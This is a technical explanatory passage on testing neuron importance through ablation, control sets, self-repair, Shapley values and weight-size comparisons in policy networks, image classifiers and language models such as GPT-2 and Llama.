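In the last hidden layer of a plain policy network, a neuron's direct and total effects on the logits are equal because no later neurons can respond. An analyst can therefore calculate the effect of an ablation there without running it. Neurons in earlier layers of such a network have no direct effect on the logits. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total that leads to the final logits, so an early component can affect the logits both directly and through later layers, and its direct and total effects can differ greatly.

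### Testing a weight-selected set

Suppose an analyst has used output weights to select five "fire neurons" from a last hidden layer of 64. A full test would go like this:

1. Before running anything, write down the action, the selected neurons, the intervention and the result that would refute the claim.
2. Record fresh episodes that played no part in the selection.
3. In each state where the agent fires, hold the observation fixed and ablate the five neurons together. Record the change in the margin between "fire" and its strongest rival, and whether the chosen action changes.
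4. Do the same with 1,000 control sets, each made up of five unselected neurons from the same layer with similar activity.
5. Compute a p-value from the selected set's rank among the controls.
6. Resample whole episodes to estimate how uncertain the effect is.
7. Repeat the ablations in states where the agent chooses other actions, to see whether the effect is specific to "fire".
8. Repeat the test with smaller and larger changes to the activations.

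An analyst who writes down what would refute the claim can't count every outcome as a success. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that interpretability studies too rarely state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong, and that researchers' many choices can then lead to misleading conclusions.

The analyst also has to check that the code ablates the right thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* examines a natural way of coding an ablation that sets the zeros one step too late, after the model has mixed the outputs of all its attention heads. The effects measured with this code had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from the corrected code, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

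The test needs to measure the margin as well as the flip rate because, as in the Othello network, an ablation can have a large effect without changing the decision. In the same paper, GPT-2-small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. It got 0% right on an arithmetic task, so its accuracy could not fall. Ablation still changed the log-probability of the right answer in both tasks.

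**Control sets.** A high flip rate is hard to interpret without controls. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that classify a speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired from a description of a picture. Zhao and colleagues selected the 0.5% of neurons that differed most between the two classes in how often they activated, and set them to zero. In one model this flipped 88% of the correct "healthy" verdicts, while ablating random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer flipped 16%. Of 24 selected sets, 7 had a significantly larger effect than the random ones. Zhao and colleagues also compared the eight sets with the largest effects to controls with similar activity, and six passed this stricter test.

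Comparing weight-selected neurons with controls of any activity level tests whether the selection finds more influential neurons than chance would. If the controls are limited to neurons with similar activity, the comparison tests whether the analyst learns anything from the large output weights beyond what activity alone could have shown.

If 7 of the 1,000 control sets have a flip rate at least as high as the selected set's, the earlier formula for null models gives

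p = (1 + 7) / (1 + 1,000) = 0.008

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the selected set as one of the possible draws, so the p-value is never zero. Ranks are safer here than another z-score, which would divide by the spread of the control effects. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, a few random sets did great damage, so that spread kept growing as the researchers drew more sets, and a z-score would therefore depend on the number of draws.

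The neurons in each control set also need to be ablated together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* saved time by measuring each head separately and averaging the results for each set, which misses any interaction between heads. In an agent's last hidden layer, ablating several neurons together changes the margin between two given actions by the sum of their separate effects, but flips in the agent's chosen action can't be summed this way.

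There are about 5 million ways to choose five neurons from the 59 unselected ones, so 1,000 control sets are easy to find unless the matching is very strict. But a z-score threshold often selects only one neuron. That leaves 63 possible controls in the layer, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. If the analyst tests one neuron for each of 18 actions, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/18, or 0.0028, so no neuron could pass, however large its effect. A firmer conclusion would require more trained agents.

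**Whole episodes.** Successive steps in a game are often nearly identical, so thousands of states may contain little independent evidence. Suppose 20 episodes of 500 steps each give a flip rate of 10%. If all 10,000 states were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.6 percentage points. If flips on any two steps of the same episode have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about ±4.2 points, the same as for about 196 independent states.

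The bootstrap accounts for this without requiring the analyst to know the correlation. The analyst draws 20 episodes at random from the 20 recorded, allowing repeats, and recomputes the flip rate. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Yavuz does the same with questions in place of episodes. A convincing result needs both the interval, which shows how much the effect might change with new episodes, and the p-value, which compares the selected neurons with others in the same episodes.

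**Specificity.** Ablating a set of neurons can affect an action more than any control does, even if the set has no special connection to that action. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.139 more on the copying task than on arithmetic. For random heads the average difference was 0.011, but it varied so much that the p-value was 0.078, and a larger run gave a p-value of 0.274. The heads clearly affected copying, but they may have been just as important for other tasks. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence of specificity, because ablating their four most influential sets did not change the models' judgements of the speaker's gender.

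Fully ablating a neuron tests only one size of change. Moving its activation a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the replacement value shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at full ablation. Cavus and colleagues used a simple version of this with their "hallucination neurons", scaling the neurons' output weights to zero, one and two times normal.

### When an important neuron seems not to matter

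Redundant neurons can fail this test and still be important, because ablating only one may flip no choices. In the last hidden layer, the change in the margin still shows each neuron's contribution, but in earlier layers the margin may barely change either. If two identical neurons each add 3 to the input of a later tanh neuron, its activation is 0.99999. Ablating one of them lowers it only to 0.995, while ablating both lowers it to 0.

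Other components can also change their behaviour after an ablation and offset part of the loss, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in the language model Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 prompts whose correct completion is a fact, such as which sport someone plays. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on 15 alternative prompts, because single replacements gave noisy results. They then compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer.

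For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and some later layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the attention layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. The model compensated even though its developers trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and so might teach a network to compensate.

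*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text, including 1 million tokens for Pythia-1B. It defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

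Part of the effect comes from normalisation, which divides the running total by its size before the model computes the logits. Suppose the total has a size of 10, the right token's logit is 8, and one head contributes 0.5 to that logit. If removing the head reduces the size to 9.8, normalisation scales the remaining 7.5 up by 10/9.8 to 7.65, so the logit falls by 0.35 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

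Later neurons also contribute to self-repair. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In over 40% of the cases tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is this kind of opposition, already present before the ablation.

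In a plain policy network, self-repair cannot hide the effect of ablating a neuron in the last hidden layer, because only the logits come after it. It could hide the effect for neurons in earlier layers, or in the last one if the network normalises that layer's output. Language models are much deeper than most policy networks, so the 70% figure may not apply to agents.

### Ablating neurons together

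The obvious remedy for both problems is to ablate the neuron and its backups together. Gong, Lu and colleagues did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) for the attention heads that help GPT-2-small supply the right name in the giving sentences. Removing the three main heads changed the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

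Backups are hard to find. A layer of 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples to test, and Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method removes the main components, then looks for others whose ablation has a larger effect than before. This takes only a few runs per candidate. The method detected the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC was about 0.40, so the method was detecting backups for the main heads specifically.

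Shapley values offer a way to share out credit among neurons that overlap. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine that all the neurons start ablated and an experimenter restores them one at a time in a random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

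Here n is the number of neurons, S is a set of neurons that does not include neuron i, and v(S) is the output when only the neurons in S are working. The sum covers every such set, and the factorials give the share of all orderings of the neurons in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose v is 1 if the agent fires and 0 otherwise, and either of two neurons is enough to make it fire. Whichever neuron is added first gets all the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Ablating them one at a time would give both a score of zero. If the agent instead fires only when both neurons are working, whichever is added second gets all the credit, and each value is again 0.5. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish backups from neurons that depend on each other.

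These values also take a lot of computation to calculate exactly. A layer of 64 neurons has about 18 billion billion subsets, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of orders, as they can for neurons in digit classifiers. Many of those subsets leave most of the layer ablated, and results from them may be a poor guide to how the network normally works.

Comparing joint and separate ablations distinguishes the two cases. The interaction between two neurons is the damage from ablating both, minus the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the two backups and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the two neurons that depend on each other.

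In *Hedonic Neurons* (ICLR 2026), Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues used this quantity to find coalitions, groups of neurons whose joint ablation has an effect different from the sum of the separate ones. They studied three language models fine-tuned to score how well a document matches a search query. They estimated the interaction between pairs of neurons within a layer, sampled 800,000 candidate groups of 2 to 10 neurons, and looked for groups that contained each member's highest-scoring partners. They ablated a neuron by resetting its weights to their values before fine-tuning, so the results concern what fine-tuning added.

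On the task of ranking passages by relevance, ablating a single coalition lowered a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.14 to 0.17. Ablating a group of neurons clustered by similar activity lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04, and ablating a random group lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02. The random groups matched the coalitions only in size, so some of the difference could come from coalition neurons that are influential individually. A better control would use groups of neurons that are individually as influential as those in the coalitions.

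Chowdhury and colleagues call a positive interaction "synergy" and interpret it as two neurons producing information that neither could produce alone. But they use the formula above, which gives backups a positive value and neurons that depend on each other a negative one when the pair raises the score. Some of their coalitions may therefore be groups of backups rather than neurons that depend on one another. Such groups would still help in deciding which neurons to ablate together.

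### When an unimportant neuron seems to matter

The opposite error can happen when an intervention puts the network in a state that never arises in play. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves, for a simple model of activations, that patching individual neurons is certain to do this if the experimenter tries enough combinations. Suppose one neuron responds to enemies on the left and another to enemies on the right, and the squares of their activations never add up to more than 1. One state gives activations of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Copying the first neuron's activation into the second state makes both 0.9, and the squares add up to 1.62. Each neuron reaches 0.9 in play, but never at the same time as the other, so the network was not trained to handle the combination.

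Resampling one neuron at a time has the same problem. An experimenter testing a set of neurons can reduce the problem by taking all the replacement values from the same second state, which at least keeps those neurons consistent with one another.

A patch can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which patching a combination of activations did this, though other researchers dispute how common it is. It also cites evidence that interactions with the rest of the network distort the results more as the patched activations move further from the originals, so it makes sense to start with small changes.

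Ahmad and colleagues provide a scale for measuring how far an intervention moves an activation. They take a pair of inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If the neuron's activation is a on the input under test and a′ on its partner, replacing a with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the average of a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two inputs, and −1 gives it the partner's activation.

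Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 when an enemy is present and 4 in the same scene without the enemy. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value in the other scene. When the enemy is present, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −5, which lowers it far more than removing the enemy would. When the enemy is absent, the same ablation is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the signal that no enemy is there. Averaging the two results mixes opposite interventions. In the four language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, the contributions of most of the later components they studied changed roughly linearly between doses of 1 and −1 and levelled off outside that range. Testing several doses between 1 and −1 is therefore more informative than a single ablation.

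An ablation can also produce a false positive by disrupting the whole network. The agent may stop firing only because it no longer does anything properly. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which uses ablations to help decide when a language model can stop reasoning, checks for this by also ablating random neurons in every state it tests. It rejects any state where the random ablations move the margin substantially, even if ablating the selected neurons moves it more.

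Damage can stop an agent with 18 actions from firing by making it choose any of the others. Making the agent fire in a state where it normally wouldn't is therefore stronger evidence than making it stop, as long as the patched values stay within their natural range. In Yavuz's results, patching in activations from the simpler question raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a set of neurons selected for that purpose mostly did damage, lowering the right answer's logit by 5.4 and raising the intermediate answer's by only 2.7. Patching was also partly disruptive, since activations from an unrelated two-step question, which carried no information about the intermediate answer, still reduced the typical margin by 85% to 92%.

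## Weight size compared with measured importance in image classifiers

Image classifiers are the best place to check whether large weights tend to have large effects, because researchers have measured both in the same networks. Much of this work comes from research on pruning, which shrinks a network by removing the parts that contribute least to its performance. A classifier's last layer also has the same form as a policy network's, with one logit per class instead of one per action.

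### Whole neurons in digit classifiers

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They ablated many combinations of hidden neurons to estimate each neuron's Shapley value, which is its average effect across those combinations. They compared these values with the average absolute size of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

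Weight size and importance had almost no correlation in networks trained without regularisation that had up to about 50 hidden neurons. The correlation was higher in wider networks, which had more neurons than the task needed. It was high in networks trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

A short calculation shows why a penalty would create this link. Suppose a classifier trains on the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the log of the probability it gives to the right class. Under an L1 penalty of strength λ, the training stops moving an output weight w only when the two forces on it balance. The penalty pulls the weight towards zero with a constant force λ, so the loss must pull it away from zero with the same force. Cross-entropy is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the output weights, so the loss rises at least as fast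 as this slope predicts when someone sets w to zero:

rise in training loss ≥ λ|w|

The more familiar penalty, weight decay (L2 regularisation), adds (λ/2)w² for each weight. Its slope is λw, so the same argument shows that the loss rises by at least λw². Without a penalty, the loss has zero slope at its minimum, so the argument guarantees only that the loss doesn't fall, whatever the size of the weight.

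At the minimum of a regularised loss, removing a large output weight must therefore raise the training loss. Ablating a neuron in the last hidden layer to zero removes all its output weights at once, so their guaranteed increases add up. But these can be tiny. With a weight decay of 0.0001, removing a weight of 0.5 is only guaranteed to raise the loss by 0.000025. This is a lower bound, so a neuron with small weights may matter far more than its weights suggest. The bound also applies to the average loss, which can rise without any example changing class.

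Regularisation also pushes the weights of neurons that do nothing useful towards zero, which raises the correlation between weight size and importance. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons, of which 160 have zero weight and zero importance. The other 40 have weights that average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and importance scores with the same average and spread but no relationship to the weights. The correlation over all 200 neurons is 0.90. It comes entirely from the difference between working and idle neurons, so it would not help an analyst find out which of the working neurons drive an action.

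Surplus neurons could have a similar effect without any penalty. If training hardly uses some of them, their weights stay near their small starting values while the weights of useful neurons grow. In a narrow network, training uses every neuron, so this contrast disappears. That would fit the pattern that Dixit and colleagues found, but computing the correlation only among neurons with substantial importance would test the shortcut better.

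### How quickly weight decay takes effect

L2 regularisation acts less directly than L1 on a single weight, because its pull weakens as the weight shrinks, but it has a stronger effect on whole ReLU neurons. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* shows that, once each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have settled at equal size, the L2 penalty is equivalent to penalising the product of the two sizes. The pull of that penalty doesn't weaken in the same way, and it tends to set all the weights of many neurons to exactly zero.

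How soon the sizes settle is a separate matter. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, followed a ReLU neuron with output weight a and incoming weights of overall size r (including the bias) through training. The difference between their squares obeys

a² − r² = (starting difference) × e^(−2λt)

where t is training time, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. A neuron's strength is |a| × r, and the output weight alone gives it away only when the difference is near zero. With no weight decay, λ is zero and the starting difference never goes away. With a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent needs about 347,000 steps to halve it. An agent can therefore train with weight decay and still finish with output weights that partly reflect its random initialisation.

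In the same paper, Xu and colleagues trained a network of 200 hidden neurons on four data points from a function that two ReLU neurons could express. With weight decay, the neurons that remained active slowly aligned into two tight groups, each made of near-copies that respond to the same inputs. The network ended up acting like a much smaller one, but each group's function was still shared among its neurons. A threshold on weight size could miss such a group, as it could miss the nine copies described earlier.

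### Filters in larger classifiers

In a convolutional network, the nearest thing to a neuron is a filter, the set of weights that produces one channel. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) ablated filters one at a time, recorded how much the loss changed, and compared the results with scores that take less computation. The table gives rank correlations within layers, where 1 means the score ranked the filters in the same order as the measured changes in loss. One network was trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The others were trained on ImageNet and then trained further to distinguish species of birds or flowers.

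| Network and task | Size of the filter's weights | Standard deviation of its activation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Weight size was the better guide to a filter's importance on the original task but by far the worse one after the network was fine-tuned for a new task, probably because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. A filter that helped to recognise cars keeps its large weights in a network that now classifies only birds, even though its activity on the new pictures shows that it contributes little.

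*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on newer ImageNet classifiers. Within layers, weight size had a rank correlation with measured importance of 0.65 in ResNet-101, 0.60 in VGG11 and 0.74 in DenseNet-201. When filters from all layers were ranked together, the figures were 0.59, 0.81 and 0.30. Pooling the layers therefore raised the correlation in VGG11 but lowered it sharply in DenseNet-201, which is another instance of the reference-group problem. The 2016 experiments had already found that raw weight size tends to favour filters in the first layers. In LeNet3, a small classifier, deleting the filters with the smallest weights did as much damage as deleting filters at random.

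A score based on the gradient of the loss did far better, with rank correlations above 0.93 when all layers were pooled. It ought to do well because, like the attribution scores described earlier, it estimates the effect of an ablation.

Correlations around 0.6 are evidence that weight size carries information about importance. But they were measured with the filters' incoming weights, not their outgoing ones. The difference would hardly matter at the exact minimum under weight decay, since *PathProx* shows that a channel's incoming and outgoing weights then have equal size, as a neuron's do. However, many of these networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned scale, so the size of the incoming weights has almost no effect on the strength of the channel's signal.

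A rank correlation over thousands of filters is also weak evidence about the few at the top, which are the ones the shortcut selects. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. Fixing the 10 filters with the highest values at their average outputs cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Doing the same to 20 random filters made no difference. A ranking could order the other 17,196 filters quite well and still miss most of these 20.

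### Single connections

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, looked directly at the top of the ranking. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so ablating one removes one connection between two units. They used LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and Mini-ImageNet (100 classes).

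The study ranked the connections by absolute weight and by how much setting each one to zero reduced accuracy, then compared the two rankings tenth by tenth. The top tenths overlapped most, but shared only about 25% of their connections. Narrowing the comparison to the top 1% or 2% did not clearly increase the overlap on CIFAR-10, but on Mini-ImageNet the very largest weights agreed better with the important ones.

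Two unrelated rankings would share 10% of their top tenths, so 25% is two and a half times what chance would give. If weight size and importance followed a joint normal distribution, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37. (The formula that Chen and colleagues print would have to average 100% over the ten intervals, so they must have computed the overlap some other way. For the top tenth, chance is 10% on any sensible reading.)

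The true agreement between weight size and importance may be stronger, because Chen and colleagues' importance ranking is very noisy. They tested on 6,000 images, so accuracy can only change in steps of 1/6,000, and most of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights must tie or differ by an image or two. They acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. In another test, on a LeNet that classified charts of futures prices, the overlap was 42%, but that classifier was right only about 55% of the time.

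**Perturbation.** They also changed all the weights in one tenth, by adding or subtracting a constant or by multiplying or dividing. They report that disturbing the top tenth removes 45–80% of accuracy under some operations, compared with 3–7% for a random tenth. These figures look like shares of the total damage, because the values for the ten intervals and the random choice add up to 100 in 15 of the 16 rows of results. They can't be losses of accuracy, because one reported loss on Mini-ImageNet is 72 points and accuracy there was never much above 40%. If the figures are shares, their ratios still show how much more damage was done by disturbing one group of weights than another.

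The ratios depend heavily on the operation. Multiplying or dividing the top tenth of weights did 12 to 29 times as much damage as doing the same to random weights, while adding or subtracting did 3 to 9 times as much. A proportional change alters large weights more, whatever their function. Multiplying by 1.1, for example, moves a weight of 0.5 by 0.05 but a weight of 0.01 by only 0.001. Chen and colleagues note this and regard the additive tests as the fairer comparison.

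Even the additive ratios may overstate the importance of large weights. The ranking pools all layers, so the top tenth probably comes mostly from layers whose weights are generally large, while the random tenth is spread over the whole network. Concentrating the same amount of disturbance in a few layers could do more damage regardless of the size of the weights disturbed. Random weights from the same layers would have been a better control.

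Chen and colleagues add that about a third of the largest tenth of weights have minimal impact, but they give no breakdown for this figure, so it is weak evidence. The evidence that small weights matter is also weak. Subtracting a constant from weights in a ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet did more damage in three low-weight intervals than in the top one. In most other low-weight intervals, it did no more damage than subtracting it from random weights, and the results have no error bars.

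**Retraining.** In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues set one tenth of the weights to zero, froze them, and retrained the rest for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance, after losing the top tenth, but recovered after losing any other tenth. Since every tenth contains the same number of weights, the number removed can't explain the difference. When the researchers divided the top tenth more finely, the lasting damage came from a narrow band near the top 0.1%.

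This result may be due to batch normalisation rather than to very large connection weights. Batch normalisation's learned scales usually start at 1, far above a typical connection weight. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them, about 0.04% of its weights, and ResNet-50 has about 26,600, or 0.11%. If the ranking included these scales, they could make up about 40% of the top 0.1% in ResNet-18 and all of it in ResNet-50. Setting them all to zero makes a ResNet give the same output for every image, and freezing them there prevents any recovery. LeNet-5, which has no batch normalisation, lost accuracy but stayed above chance. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they ranked the scales. If they did, the experiment shows the effect of switching off whole channels and gives little evidence about large connections.

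Retraining also differs from ablation in that it tests whether the remaining weights can learn to compensate for the removed ones. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained 37,000 models to compare the loss just after pruning with performance after retraining. The correlation between the two was negligible in ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and in larger models. A weight can therefore be easy to replace through retraining even if it is essential to the trained network's current decisions, which are the ones that matter for identifying which neuron caused an action.

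### From classifiers to policy networks

Neither Dixit and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues isolate output weights. One study averages a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and the other pools connections from every layer. Both studies also measure performance over many images, whereas a "fire neuron" is supposed to change a particular choice. A neuron could strongly affect overall accuracy through its effect on classes unrelated to the one an analyst named it after.

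*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) keeps a trained network's hidden layers and fits a new output layer under a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties, so that each class depends on only a few features. Someone could do the same for an agent by fitting a new output layer to its recorded choices. The new weights would be easier to inspect, and by the calculation above, the large ones would have some guaranteed effect on the fit. But the result is a new policy. As with the "hallucination neurons", the penalty may also have kept only one of a group of similar neurons, all of which the original agent uses.

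The classifier results suggest that weight size can be informative in an ordinary agent, to a degree that depends on how the network trained and how much spare capacity it has. It should be most informative in an agent with a wide last layer that trained for a long time under strong regularisation. The Atari agents described earlier have 64 neurons in each hidden layer, not far above the size at which Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation in unregularised networks. The comparison is loose because the agents' tanh neurons don't have the scaling problem of ReLU neurons.

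Agents may also resemble the fine-tuned classifiers more than the other classifiers, because the states an agent encounters change as it improves, while a classifier usually trains on the same pictures throughout. A neuron that learned large weights for escaping from a corner early in training may keep them long after the agent has stopped getting stuck there, especially without weight decay. Its output weights would then reflect its past use, and we would have to look at its activity in current play to tell whether it still does anything.

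## Neurons chosen by their output weights in language models

In several studies of language models, researchers selected individual neurons by their weights and then intervened on them. These studies test the shortcut more directly than the work on image classifiers does.

A language model chooses its next token much as a policy network chooses an action, with one logit for every token in its vocabulary. But a neuron's output weights feed into the running total described earlier rather than directly into the logits. In GPT-2 Small this total has 768 numbers, so each neuron has 768 output weights. After the last layer, the model normalises the total and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has a row of 768 weights for each of the 50,257 tokens, to get the logits.

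Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the same matrix gives the neuron's weight to each token, the counterpart of a weight to an action. If the neuron's output weights are w₁ to w₇₆₈ and the token's row is u₁ to u₇₆₈, then

weight to token = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u₇₆₈w₇₆₈

Suppose the running total had only three numbers and a neuron's output weights were 2, −1 and 0.5. If the row for "dog" is 1, −1, 0, the neuron's weight to "dog" is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. If the row for "the" is −1, 0, 2, the neuron's weight to "the" is −2 + 0 + 1 = −1. When the neuron is active, it promotes "dog" and suppresses "the".

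*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this vocabulary projection and treats its results as an approximation. The calculation leaves out the normalisation and, for a neuron before the last layer, any effect the neuron has through later layers.

The large vocabulary also makes chance findings common. The last layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. If their weights to a given token were normally distributed, about four would have a z-score above 3 by chance, or about 208,000 neuron-token pairs across the whole vocabulary. An unusually large weight to "dog" is therefore unremarkable, but chance is a much less likely explanation when a neuron's top tokens are "dog", "puppy" and the word for dog in other languages.

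### A "dog neuron" and a "California neuron"

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, found a neuron with such a list in Llama 3.1 8B. The search covered 458,752 neurons in less than eight seconds. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 stood out for "dog", and neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer, stood out for "California", along with "Sacramento" and "LA".

Davies then clamped each neuron, fixing its activation at values from −500 to 500. After the words "My favourite animal is", strongly positive values raised the probability of "dog" above 0.9 and strongly negative values lowered it to zero. In the chat-trained version of the model, clamping the neuron at 145 made it choose dogs whenever Davies asked for its favourite animal.

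After "I live in", a strongly negative activation of the California neuron, neuron 313, raised the probability of "California" to nearly 1, instead of a positive one doing so. The likely reason is that Davies multiplied the unembedding by the neurons' incoming weights, which determine what a neuron responds to, and not by their outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the running total. Neuron 313's outgoing weights probably point away from "California", so it promotes the word only when its activation is negative, which is possible in this model. Reading the outgoing weights could have revealed this without running the model.

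Steering is almost certain to work on neurons with large output weights. Davies didn't select these two neurons by their output weights, so clamping them could have failed. The results show that the two neurons can control the words, but we can't tell how much they affect ordinary text, because Davies doesn't report their usual activations and didn't clamp any other neurons for comparison.

This kind of search also returns a best match even when no match is good. When Davies searched for "Dumbledore", the best match was a neuron for "wizard", and clamping it made the model talk about wizards but not about Dumbledore.

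### Neurons that promote or suppress a group of tokens

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used outgoing weights to study neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They found many neurons in the later layers whose weights promote or suppress clear sets of tokens. Some promote a related group, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most other tokens alone. Others suppress such a group. A third type splits the vocabulary, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, neurons that promote a group became more common through the second half of the network, and neurons that suppress a group became much more common at the very end.

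Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing neurons are active far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. An analyst who looked only at activity would conclude that a neuron active just before years promotes years. Checking its output weights would correct this mistake, because they lower the logits of years. The researchers suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and weaken the prediction.

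They also found clusters of neurons that affect the same tokens and so may back one another up.

A token list can also miss a neuron's main effect, which may be on a later attention head. Attention heads often direct all their attention to the marker at the start of the text, and most heads output very little when they do. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output weights would push a later head to attend to this marker. They found one in layer 4 that acts on a head in layer 5. When they deleted the neuron's contribution to that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

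### Entropy neurons

Weight decay penalises large weights, so Gurnee and colleagues expected the neurons with the largest weights to be important. Most of these neurons were "relatively uninteresting", and were mainly ones that respond to the marker at the start of the text. One exception was the neuron with the 15th-largest weights in a GPT-2 Medium model. Its weights to the different tokens varied less than those of any other neuron in the model, so it hardly favoured any token over another.

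They called it an entropy neuron, because it changes the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. It works through LayerNorm, the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before the unembedding:

1. The neuron adds its activation times its output weights to the running total.
2. These weights point in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores, so the neuron adds almost nothing to any logit directly.
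3. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the total's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The neuron's large output raises that standard deviation.
4. Everything else in the total is now divided by a larger number, so the logits move closer together and the probabilities even out.

Suppose the total has a size of 10 and three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. An entropy neuron then adds an output of size 17.3 at right angles to the total, which raises its size to √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20. The logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The first token is still the most likely, but a model that samples will choose it less often.

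The formula for the decision margin in a plain policy network does not account for this effect. The difference between the neuron's weights to any two tokens is close to zero, yet the neuron halves the margin. An agent that normalises its last hidden layer could have similar neurons. If the agent samples its actions, these neurons could make its play more or less random without favouring any action.

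To test the mechanism, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The LayerNorm divisor and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. In some cases, though, raising the activation lowered the entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

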